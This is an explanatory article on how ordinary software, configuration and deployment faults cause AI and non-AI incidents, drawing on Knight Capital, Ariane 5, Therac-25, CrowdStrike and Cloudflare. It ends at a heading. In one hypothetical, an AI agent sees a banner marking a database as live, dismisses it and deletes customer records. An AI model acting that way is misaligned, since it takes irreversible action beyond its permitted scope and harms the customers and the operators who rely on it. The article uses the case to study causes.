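# Ordinary software faults, configuration errors and integration bugs behind AI incidents

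## The software around an AI model and what counts as a conventional fault

An AI assistant is a computer program with a trained model inside it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which developers set by running a training program over text and scored examples of answers. Other software has to load the weights onto chips, give the model its input, turn the numbers it computes into words and deliver those words to the user. Engineers call this software, together with the hardware it runs on, the serving stack. Most of the stack is ordinary software with ordinary bugs, and when it breaks, users often notice only that the assistant has suddenly become worse.

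An AI system can fail because of a conventional fault or because of the model's learned behavior, and it is easy to misjudge which. A conventional fault is an error in code, configuration, data handling, hardware or operation that makes a system run differently from how its builders intended. Learned behavior is what the trained model does when it runs exactly as intended. An engineer can often correct a configuration file in minutes, but changing what a model has learned usually takes more training, and the result is less certain.

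### From a typed question to a displayed answer

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's assistant whether she can still cancel a booking. Typically, a front-end server first chooses which of many machines running copies of the model will handle the request. vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine (the program that loads the model's weights and computes its output), scores each copy as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number already running, then picks the copy with the lowest score (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). A bug in the router can send the question to machines set up for a different job. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced a period of degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025 to bugs in routing logic and elsewhere.

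The next step is assembling the prompt. The harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, keeps its history and carries out its tool calls, combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and the new question into the text the model will read. When a conversation is too long to fit, the harness has to drop or condense something, and it can drop the wrong thing. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic on a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

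The travel assistant also needs the company's cancellation policy, which is probably not in the model's weights, so retrieval supplies it. Software cuts documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and fetches the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications built this way. One of them, Webui, computed the vector from a document's topic labels alone, so a new document with the same topics overwrote the old one, and the model would still answer fluently from the documents that remained.

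Models read text as numbered units called tokens. A chat template first puts the conversation into the exact string format used in the model's training, with markers showing who is speaking, and a tokenizer then converts the string to numbers. Either step can introduce small errors. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labelled 929 bugs from five engines, including a llama.cpp tokenizer bug that wrongly split strings such as "china". Such errors may not cause a crash, because the model still receives valid numbers.

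The computation runs once over the whole prompt and then once for each new token, with a cache holding intermediate results. To save money, the engine handles many users at once. According to Gordic, vLLM joins their requests end to end into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to keep each request from using the others' tokens. Small errors in this code change the answer. Liu and colleagues found a vLLM bug in the calculation that encodes each token's position. They also found a case in another engine that produced wrong tokens because someone had converted a model to 8-bit numbers while the engine expected a 16-bit format. Storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits is called quantization. Chips can also cause silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result that no hardware check reports.

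Each pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampler then picks a token. Usually, the probability of picking token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is a setting called temperature. A higher temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens. In one llama.cpp sampler, parallel workers shared a running variable by mistake, so work on one request could change which tokens were picked for another.

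The engine repeats this until it reaches an end marker, a length limit or a stop phrase. Software then converts the tokens back to text, and many products pass the text through a filter, often a smaller model, that looks for forbidden content. A classic mistake in such checks is to treat no answer as approval, so that when the filter's server times out, the text goes through unchecked. Errors can also occur when the text is displayed. In one llama.cpp bug, special characters appeared correctly on the command line but not when the same program ran as a server.

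### The training side

Training has its own software pipeline. In the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, Google engineer McGlohon draws it as a line from raw data through processing to training and then to use, and marks where code, configuration and data can each change.

Programs first collect, filter and label the data a model will learn from. A typical failure is training–serving skew, a difference between how software computes a model's inputs in training and in use. *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, written by Google engineers for O'Reilly, gives the example of a field that holds a zip code but that the serving system treats as a cost. Later, in reinforcement learning, a reward function (code or another model) scores the model's outputs so that training can favor those with high scores. A misplaced minus sign makes training favor the worst outputs instead.

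Training updates the weights through repeated small corrections. In the simplest form, *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*, the program finds the direction in which the error *L* grows fastest and moves the current weights *w* a small step the other way, with η setting the step size. Large runs last long enough that machines fail partway through, so the program saves snapshots and restarts from them. If a snapshot does not record how far the run had got through its data, the restarted run will skip some examples or learn from others twice.

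A serving fault ends when someone repairs the server. A training fault stays in the weights after someone has corrected the code.

### A test for telling faults from learned behavior

Dependability engineering, the study of why computer systems fail, had settled vocabulary for this long before chatbots. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined a failure as the moment when the delivered service departs from correct service, an error as the bad internal state that may lead there, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. They also distinguished failures that trigger a warning from failures that do not. Engineers now often call the unannounced kind a silent failure, meaning that the system keeps running and reports no error while its output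 is wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues used that phrase for a system that delivers nothing at all.)

Most AI incidents can be classified by asking whether the same weights, run as their builders intended, would have caused the same harm. If not, a conventional fault was necessary for the harm.

In a clear hypothetical case, two parents ask a pharmacy's AI assistant about fever medicine at the same moment, one for a toddler and one for a teenager. A bug in the code that stores recent answers swaps the replies, and the toddler gets a teenager's dose. The same model would have given each parent the right dose if that code had worked, so this is a conventional fault, and retraining the model would not fix it.

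Suppose a company tells an AI agent to delete old records from a test copy of its customer database. Someone has pasted the wrong address into a settings file, so the agent connects to the live database. Before deleting anything, the agent reads a banner identifying the database as live. It writes in its reasoning that the banner is probably a leftover, and carries on. With the right address, the same model would have deleted only test records. The customers' records would also have survived if a more careful model had stopped at the banner to ask, so the harm required both the wrong address and the agent's decision to continue. An investigator therefore has to check whether the harm would still have happened with the software repaired, and whether it would have happened with a more careful model in the same broken setup.

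Because samplers choose words partly at random, applying the test to real incidents means comparing how often the harm occurs with and without the fault. If correctly run weights give a dangerous answer to 1 request in 100 and a faulty server raises that to 5 in 100, the fault causes roughly four in five of the dangerous answers, but nobody can tell which individual answers it caused.

For a fault in training code, the fair comparison is with the weights that the training program would have produced had it worked as intended. If a typing error reverses the sign of the reward, training builds the effect into the weights, and even software that runs those weights perfectly will reproduce the harm. A literal reading of the test would therefore classify the error as learned behavior. Checking against the intended weights may take a whole new training run, so the answer is more often inferred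 than measured.

Shao and colleagues use a related but broader test. They count something as an integration failure only if changing how the components interact could reduce it, without retraining the model or patching outside libraries. ChatIQ, a chatbot in their sample, correctly retrieved an email about a meeting and then made up an annual gathering that the email never mentioned. They class this as a software defect because a clearer instruction in the prompt would make such fabrications less common. By the counterfactual test it looks like learned behavior, since the software ran as its developers had written it, and a problem can originate in the model even if changes outside the model reduce it.

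### Faults and bad decisions

Everything so far depends on what the builders intended, and intention also separates a fault from a decision that turned out badly. Suppose a company moves its servers to lower-precision arithmetic to save money, knowing that answers will get slightly worse, and one of the worse answers hurts a customer. That harm results from the company's decision. If a server had instead loaded the low-precision version because of a typing error, the harm would result from a fault, even though the customer would see exactly the same thing.

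Avižienis and colleagues count both nondeliberate mistakes and deliberate bad decisions as faults. The bad decisions generally result from trade-offs with performance, convenience or cost. This broad definition suits people who must make a machine dependable whatever the reason for its failures. The narrower sense, in which the system did what nobody intended, is more useful for judging how much harm careful engineering could prevent, because review and testing mostly catch departures from a plan and do much less about a bad plan that everyone has approved.

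It is not always clear what counts as a conventional fault. According to the same paper, people often recognize a deliberate fault as a fault only after a failure. A system can also meet its written specification and still do something its users find unacceptable, and a company that has just had an accident may prefer to describe a decision as a bug.

### Why shares of "root causes" depend on the labelling rule

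The database example has two necessary causes, and bigger accidents tend to have more. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argues that well-defended systems fail only when several small failures combine, each necessary but sufficient only together. He calls picking out a single root cause "fundamentally wrong". Kitchen Soap (2012), an engineering blog, applied the same argument to website outages. Health-care investigations follow it only loosely. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* counted 923 contributing factors in 300 investigations, an average of about three each, though 23% of the investigations identified none.

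Cook's conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. Even if no cause acted alone, one can still ask whether removing a given cause would have prevented the harm. But his argument does undercut any unqualified claim that some percentage of incidents "were caused by" software, because the figure depends on how the labeler classifies incidents when two causes fit.

Labelers following the annotation guide in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, so they would attribute the deletion of the customer records to the agent. A rule that picked the earliest departure from the plan would attribute it to the settings file. Liu and colleagues assign a bug to every category that fits, so their 929 bugs carry 1,053 cause labels and their percentages are shares of labels. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) labelled two cases of model-fabricated legal material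 by their consequence, legal liability, rather than by the fabrication itself. A second labeler agreed with the first on all 20 incidents in a sample that included both cases. This agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but a different rule applied just as consistently would give different totals.

The choice of incidents matters as much. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) excluded cloud-provider outages unless the AI system's design had made them worse. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 incidents into infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operational failures. None of these four classes covers learned behavior, so the study could not have attributed any incidents to it.

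The public incident databases don't settle what counts as a conventional fault either. The AI Incident Database, as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), covers any alleged harm or near harm in which "an AI system is implicated", which includes both a routing bug and a model's bad judgment. Several schemes for classifying causes exist, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), nobody has applied one across the full database. This would be hard to do well because the entries come from news articles and, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, identifying causes takes more information than the public usually has.

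### The standard engineering defenses

Software engineers use several familiar defenses against conventional faults, most of them older than language models. In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it is merged. A unit test runs one small piece of code and checks its result against a known answer. An end-to-end test sends a request through the whole system, which can expose faults that appear only when parts interact.

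Model outputs vary, so exact answers are hard to write down in advance. Engineers can instead compare outputs with a reference, for instance by running the same input through a slower, trusted implementation and checking that the results match. The Google engineers writing for O'Reilly recommend a "golden set" of queries with expected responses, partly to guard against mix-ups like the one between the zip code and the cost.

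Other practices limit the damage from a bad change that gets through. A staged rollout releases the change to a small share of machines or users first and widens it only if measurements stay normal. Rollback returns the system to its previous version, and it needs rehearsal. In one Google outage, new models could not work with older copies of the serving program, and the same mismatch slowed the rollback. A feature flag turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. It makes a bad feature quick to disable, but it leaves unused code in place that someone may later switch on by accident.

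Monitoring collects measurements from the running system and alerts people when they look wrong. Error counts and response times will not reveal a wrong answer that arrives promptly, so AI services also need some measure of quality, such as user feedback. Simple checks are still useful, since several Google teams discovered that a model they had deployed was not connected to the serving system at all. Automatic limits act without waiting for a person. For example, they can stop a program once it has spent a set amount of money or deleted a set number of records. A limit of one hundred deletions would have saved most of the customer database, whether the settings file or the agent was at fault.

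## Official investigations of reused and dormant code

The software in Knight Capital's stock-order router, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Therac-25 radiation machine followed only rules that people had written, so their accidents show how much harm faulty automation can do without a trained model. Investigators also had records that outsiders rarely get after an AI incident: a regulator's findings on Knight's servers and emails, memory recovered from the rocket's wreckage, and depositions and government files on the radiation machine.

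### Knight Capital, 2003 to 2012

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, its software traded more than 397 million shares while processing 212 small customer orders. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Its account begins in 2003, nine years before the accident.

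The software at fault was a router called SMARS, which split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. This did no harm at the time because Power Peg ran only when an order carried a certain flag (a yes-or-no marker), which Knight no longer used.

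In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disconnected the counter from Power Peg, so nothing would stop Power Peg if anyone started it again. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change. It stayed idle for seven years, so the break did no harm during that time.

Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a program for small investors' orders, to begin on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote new router code for these orders and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate it. The same update was supposed to delete Power Peg, so the flag would have only one meaning. Knight installed the new code in stages starting on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. On that server the flag still started Power Peg. The staged rollout did not reveal this fault in the days before August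 1, presumably because no flagged orders would arrive until the program opened.

At about 8:01 on August 1, orders for early trading triggered automatic internal emails at Knight that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. After the opening, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth continuously sent child orders for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

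Knight's engineers then tried to fix the problem by rolling back the seven servers that had the new code. This restored the old version, which was causing the problem, and because flagged orders were still coming in, those seven servers began to run Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes the router obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others, and these positions eventually cost it over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

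An automatic limit could have ended the incident much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but no software enforced it. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send erroneous orders.

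### Which of Knight's errors mattered most

Commentators broadly accept this sequence but disagree about what to blame. Announcing the settlement, the SEC (2013) named "two critical technology missteps", the 2005 code move and the 2012 deployment. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, calls the missing retest in 2005 the biggest failure and the unchecked deployment perhaps the least egregious. Seven (2014), in *Knightmare*, blames the deployment and concludes that releases should be fully automated and repeatable. TechWell's *What Knight Capital Group Needs to Know about DevOps* (2012), published within weeks of the accident, stresses that the system had no switch to halt the trades.

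Automating the installation may not have prevented the failure at Knight Capital. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a "second- or third-hand" account based partly on insiders' recollections, reports that operations staff already used a script to install the code, and that the script skipped a server that was down for maintenance but still reported success. The account's details call for caution, since it lists ten servers where the SEC counted eight. If it is right about the script, the automated release itself failed silently.

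The leftover code, the broken counter, the reused flag and the missed server were probably all necessary to start the flood of orders, so there is little point in ranking them. With a working counter, for example, the eighth server would have filled its orders by an obsolete method and stopped. The failed fix and the missing limits mattered only later, when they determined how large the loss became.

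A limit on what the router could send out looks like the most valuable safeguard against another accident, since it would have worked whatever the bug was. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Varma disputes that the router needed its own checks, and compares this to making every routine in a program verify the customer's password again. The comparison seems wrong, because Knight's 212 orders were valid when they reached the router and the error arose inside it. Repeating the earlier checks would therefore have found nothing, and only a check on the output could have caught the error.

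Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argues that the SEC's job was to find broken rules, and that a list of things people failed to do cannot explain why their choices made sense to them at the time. Stock trading also has no independent accident investigator like the one for aviation, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. This is a fair criticism of the SEC's order as a guide to how Knight's engineers worked. It matters less for the technical failure, because one can establish what the eighth server did without knowing why the technician missed it. It also leaves doubt about the SEC's suggestion that a simple double-check could have averted the accident, since nobody outside Knight knows how carefully a second technician would have looked.

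### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The units that measured its position and movement ran nearly the same software that had worked on Ariane 4. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the conversion of a single number.

The software included a routine for aligning the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, a leftover from a feature that let controllers restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

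The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed within that limit while the routine ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert.

The rocket could have survived an error in a useless routine, but the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error, on the assumption that errors came from random hardware failures and a backup could take over. The backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened, and the resulting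 forces tore the rocket apart.

The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four. They left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had tested this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the units' specification, and full simulations of the flight used software stand-ins for the units. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

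### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated tumors with either electrons or X-rays. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on lawsuits, correspondence and the files of government regulators.

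The Therac-25's software drew on code from two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. The company decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software checks. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. The analysis gave the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion without justifying the number.

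In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays, which, according to Leveson, needs a current about 100 times as strong, and it did not register the correction. Another part read the new entry and moved the turntable, which carries the equipment that spreads or filters the beam, into position for electrons. Nothing checked that the two settings matched. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first overdose, the same keystrokes led to a fatal overdose for a second patient in Tyler.

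Leveson and Turner also describe how Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked for the problem in his center's Therac-20. He had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. The students made unusual edits at the console. Borger found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses and that the same bug was responsible. The older machine's protective circuits had been stopping the beam, and nobody had looked for a software error because there had been no injuries.

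Correcting the bug did not make the Therac-25 safe. Leveson and Turner recount that in February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration attributed another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, to a second software defect. The eventual redesign added hardware safeguards against software errors.

### Assumptions that nobody tested

Old code became dangerous in each of these accidents because the system around it had changed. Power Peg was safe only while its counter was connected or its flag went unused. The alignment routine was safe only on a rocket that gained horizontal speed slowly. The Therac software was safe only with circuits that could block the beam, although its programmer may never have considered this a requirement. Engineers call such a condition an implicit assumption. The code works properly only if the condition holds, but nothing in the code or its tests checks it.

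Ordinary testing tends to miss this kind of fault because engineers usually write tests from a specification, which won't include a condition nobody has noticed. Engineers rigorously tested Ariane's guidance units for heat, vibration and other physical stresses, sometimes beyond what the flight would require, but never for the flight path itself. A long record of success can also mislead. Ariane 4's successful flights were evidence that the software worked at that rocket's speeds, but they didn't test it at Ariane 5's. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, so reusing a module does not guarantee safety in the new system.

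The Lions board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives, and check each one against the limits of the equipment. It also recommended that no function run during flight unless the rocket needed it. Removing unneeded code is good advice, but the removal can itself go wrong, as it did at Knight, where the accident began with an update that should have deleted Power Peg. AI products can also contain old code, and xAI blamed deprecated code for offensive posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025.

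### A causal chain but no frequency

An inquiry can establish the whole chain of causes if it has enough records. The Ariane case has the strongest evidence of the three because investigators recovered both guidance units, read their memory, examined the code and reproduced the failure. The Therac-25 evidence is thinner. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how the manufacturer developed its software, or any information about the background of the one programmer who wrote it. The doses also remain uncertain because clinics got very different results when they simulated the faults.

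Inquiries of this kind can't show how common such faults are. Investigators chose these accidents because people died or the losses were enormous. Faults without such consequences, such as a dormant function that never runs or a fuse that blows in a teaching hospital, don't get an inquiry. Leveson and Turner thought that most computer-related accidents came from faulty requirements, such as a condition the designers had left out, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors at all. Ariane fits this view well, but they gave no count to support it. The Therac-25's own history doesn't provide a rate either. The Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, but the bug occurred only when an operator edited quickly at the wrong moment, so a clinic with slower typists might have run the same software for much longer without hurting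 anyone.

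## Post-incident reports on updates sent to every machine at once

Knight's accident began with one server that an update had missed. An update can also cause trouble by reaching every machine within minutes, and such updates are usually data, not code. Many programs read files of settings, rules or lists while they run, so a company can change what a program does without releasing a new version. Companies often test a new version for days and release it in stages, but send out a new configuration file immediately because the change seems small or urgent. A file that a program can't handle can crash it as easily as a bug in its own code. If all the machines, including the spares, run the same program and receive the same file, they fail together, which is also why Ariane's backup unit didn't help.

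Most of what outsiders know about these outages comes from reports by the companies that caused them. The companies' engineers had the code and logs, so the reports are good evidence of what broke. The reports contain much less about why the companies accepted the risk of updating every machine at once.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack. Its sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new versions of the sensor, then released them to its own computers, and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of rules for recognizing new attack techniques took a faster route.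 An automatic validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it to customers' machines, whichever sensor version they had chosen.

The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type was defined with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Until July, every such rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific criterion in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20 and treated whatever came next in memory as an address. The address was invalid, which caused Windows to crash.

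CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch because none of them ran the new rule in the real program. All 12 automated test cases had used a wildcard in the 21st field. The validator compared the new rule with the definition, which also had 21 fields. Four earlier updates of this type had worked, and CrowdStrike cited that record as one reason for trusting the July rules. Those updates, like Ariane 4's flights, had run only under conditions in which the fault could not appear.

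CrowdStrike's bad file was live for 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it. Machines that already had it were hard to repair because the sensor loads early when Windows starts, so they could crash again before downloading the corrected file.

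CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired network because it connects faster. If the machine crashed again, someone had to start it in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, following instructions such as Microsoft's *KB5042421*. Machines with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22. By July 29, ten days after the 78-minute error, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update.

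Afterwards, CrowdStrike supplied the missing value, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing each new rule in the system that would run it. It also started releasing rule files to successively larger groups of machines, waiting after each group to collect measurements, and let customers decide when and where to install them. The length check alone would have prevented this crash. The staged rollout is probably the more important change, because it limits the damage from bugs nobody anticipated.

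The root cause analysis lists the lack of a staged rollout as a finding but does not explain it. Speed is the likely reason, since CrowdStrike designed these files for quick responses to new threats. If so, skipping the stages was a decision, and only the missing value was a fault in the narrow sense. The decision looks poor for this update, which was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, because a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm.

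### Cloudflare, November 2025

An outage at Cloudflare involved a machine learning model, whereas the CrowdStrike update did not involve the ones in Falcon. Cloudflare's network relays traffic between websites and their visitors, and its bot-detection model scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. Website owners use the scores to decide which visitors to block. The model bases its scores on a list of features, which are traits of a request. A database query rebuilt the file containing this list every few minutes, and Cloudflare's software then sent the file across the whole network.

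In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC on November 18. The change let users see descriptions of underlying tables whose data they could already read. The query that generated the feature file looked up a table's columns by table name, without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned columns from the underlying tables, which added duplicate features to the file.

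Cloudflare's proxy, the program that relays the traffic, had memory reserved for 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. The bad file contained more than 200. Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled. The proxy's code detected that the file was too large and returned an error. The code that received the error could not handle it and crashed, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

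This was a conventional fault, even though it reached the network through a machine learning component. With the correct file, the same model would have scored the same traffic normally. The file crashed the newer version of the proxy, but some customers were still on an older version, which kept running and gave every request a score of zero. As a result, websites that blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. To the owners of those websites, the fault would have looked like a bad model.

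An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. They first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, also coincidentally went down at the same time. The network failures were intermittent because Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, so each run of the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database handled it. The gradual rollout made the fault harder to diagnose, and it did not limit the damage because the file built from that database still went everywhere at once.

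Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing similar outages, contrasts the company's configuration changes with its software releases. New software went first to employees' traffic, then to free users and then to larger shares of customers, with automatic rollback if measurements looked wrong, whereas a configuration change reached 90% of servers within seconds. Another configuration change, on December 5, cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The plan puts the November outage at two hours and ten minutes, but the postmortem's timeline shows about three hours between the first errors and the main repair.

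By May 2026, Cloudflare had introduced staged rollouts with automatic rollback for configuration on the systems that handle customers' traffic. If those systems cannot read a new file, they now keep using the last good one where possible. Cloudflare expects that the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That prediction is believable for a fault that crashes the first machines it reaches.

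### Firebase, September 2026

Falling back to an old file also kept a more recent outage from becoming much worse. Many iPhone apps contain Google's Firebase analytics code, which measures how people use the apps and fetches its settings from Google. Mourits and Kahn (2026) explain in *Google Analytics for Firebase iOS SDK outage on September 28, 2026* that Google removed an unneeded feature flag in a two-line change but left a reference to it in the code inside the apps. The apps crashed when that code looked for the missing flag.

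Google uses these flags as emergency switches to disable bad features and releases changes to them globally, so the safety mechanism spread the fault. In *Thousands of iOS apps started crashing because of Google (wait, what?)*, Gangwar (2026) reports that some apps crashed more than 5,000 times as often as usual. But an affected app generally crashed once and then returned to its previous settings, so phones did not need the manual repairs that CrowdStrike's customers had to make to their computers.

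Firerun's *Firebase Postmortem Blames a Two-Line Cleanup for iOS Crashes* (2026) reports that crash alerts rose 18 minutes after the bad settings began to go out, and that Google's engineers needed another 77 minutes to find the cause and 36 more to finish the rollback. As at Cloudflare, most of the delay came after the first alarm. An automatic rollback could have removed much of that delay, because software can reverse the latest change before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

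### How many users a first stage protects

Suppose that 12 million people use a service once a day at evenly spread times, so 500,000 arrive each hour. The company releases a faulty update to 1% of users for an hour and then to everyone. If *r* is the number of users arriving per hour, *p* the share in the first stage, *S* the length of that stage and *T* the time until engineers stop the update, the number of users exposed is

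*r* × [*p* × min(*T*, *S*) + max(0, *T* − *S*)].

| Time until engineers stop the update | Users exposed by a full push | Users exposed with 1% for the first hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 hour | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 hours | 1,500,000 | 1,005,000 |
| 24 hours | 12,000,000 | 11,505,000 |

A first stage limited to 1% of machines prevents 99% of the exposure if engineers stop the update within the hour, but only a third if they take three hours. If CrowdStrike had stopped its update during such a stage, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging limits the damage this way only if the fault appears during the first stage, and Knight's did not.

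The table assumes that engineers notice a fault equally fast in both cases. This is reasonable for crashes, since a few dead machines are enough to trigger an alarm, but much less so if the company relies on user complaints. Suppose one in 1,000 exposed users complains and engineers act after 100 complaints. About 100,000 people will then encounter the fault before anyone acts, however the company releases the update. A full push would reach that many people in 12 minutes. The 1% stage would produce about five complaints in its hour, so the company would go on to release the update to everyone. A small first stage is therefore useful only if the company has a measurement that can detect the fault in a small sample.

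### What carries over to hosted AI models

A company that hosts an AI model is in a similar position to Cloudflare. Millions of people and many other companies' products may depend on one serving stack, and the provider can change it without asking them. Customers can often choose which model they use, but not which version of the inference engine runs it. AI providers rarely publish how often they change this software. In one week, Cloudflare began more than 50 deployments of the system that runs its customers' programs. Several changes a week at a large AI provider would therefore not be surprising.

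An AI provider should be able to recover from a bad update much more easily than CrowdStrike's customers could, because the model and its software run on machines the provider controls, and its engineers can restore the previous version centrally. But a rollback can't undo what people have already done based on wrong answers, or restore records that an agent has deleted. Models that people download and run themselves are closer to the CrowdStrike case, because the publisher can release a corrected file but cannot make anyone install it.

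A bad update to an AI model's serving stack is likely to be harder to detect, because the model may keep producing fluent but worse answers, much as Cloudflare's older proxy kept working while it gave every visitor a score of zero. Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025 lasted weeks, far longer than the incident in the last row of the table. A 1% stage offers little protection against such faults unless the provider compares the quality of answers from the new and old versions before expanding the rollout.

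How the provider chooses the 1% also affects how many users the update reaches. If it updates 1% of its servers and sends each request to a server at random, a user who makes *n* requests has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of reaching an updated server at least once. That is 39% for 50 requests and 87% for an agent that calls the model 200 times during a task. Most of the agent's calls would still go to servers with the old version, but one bad answer can spoil a long task. Assigning 1% of users to the new version, and keeping them on it, would limit the exposure to those users.

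## Studies that count the causes of outages and bugs

A postmortem explains one outage, and the company responsible decides whether to publish it. To find out which causes are common, researchers have to classify a large set of incidents by cause and count them. Teams at Google and Microsoft have done this with internal records, and other researchers have used the public bug reports of open-source projects. Most of the causes they counted were ordinary, such as overloaded servers, wrong settings and worn-out chips. The exact percentages are much less reliable than this general finding, because each team chose and labelled its incidents differently.

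### Outages of one Google pipeline

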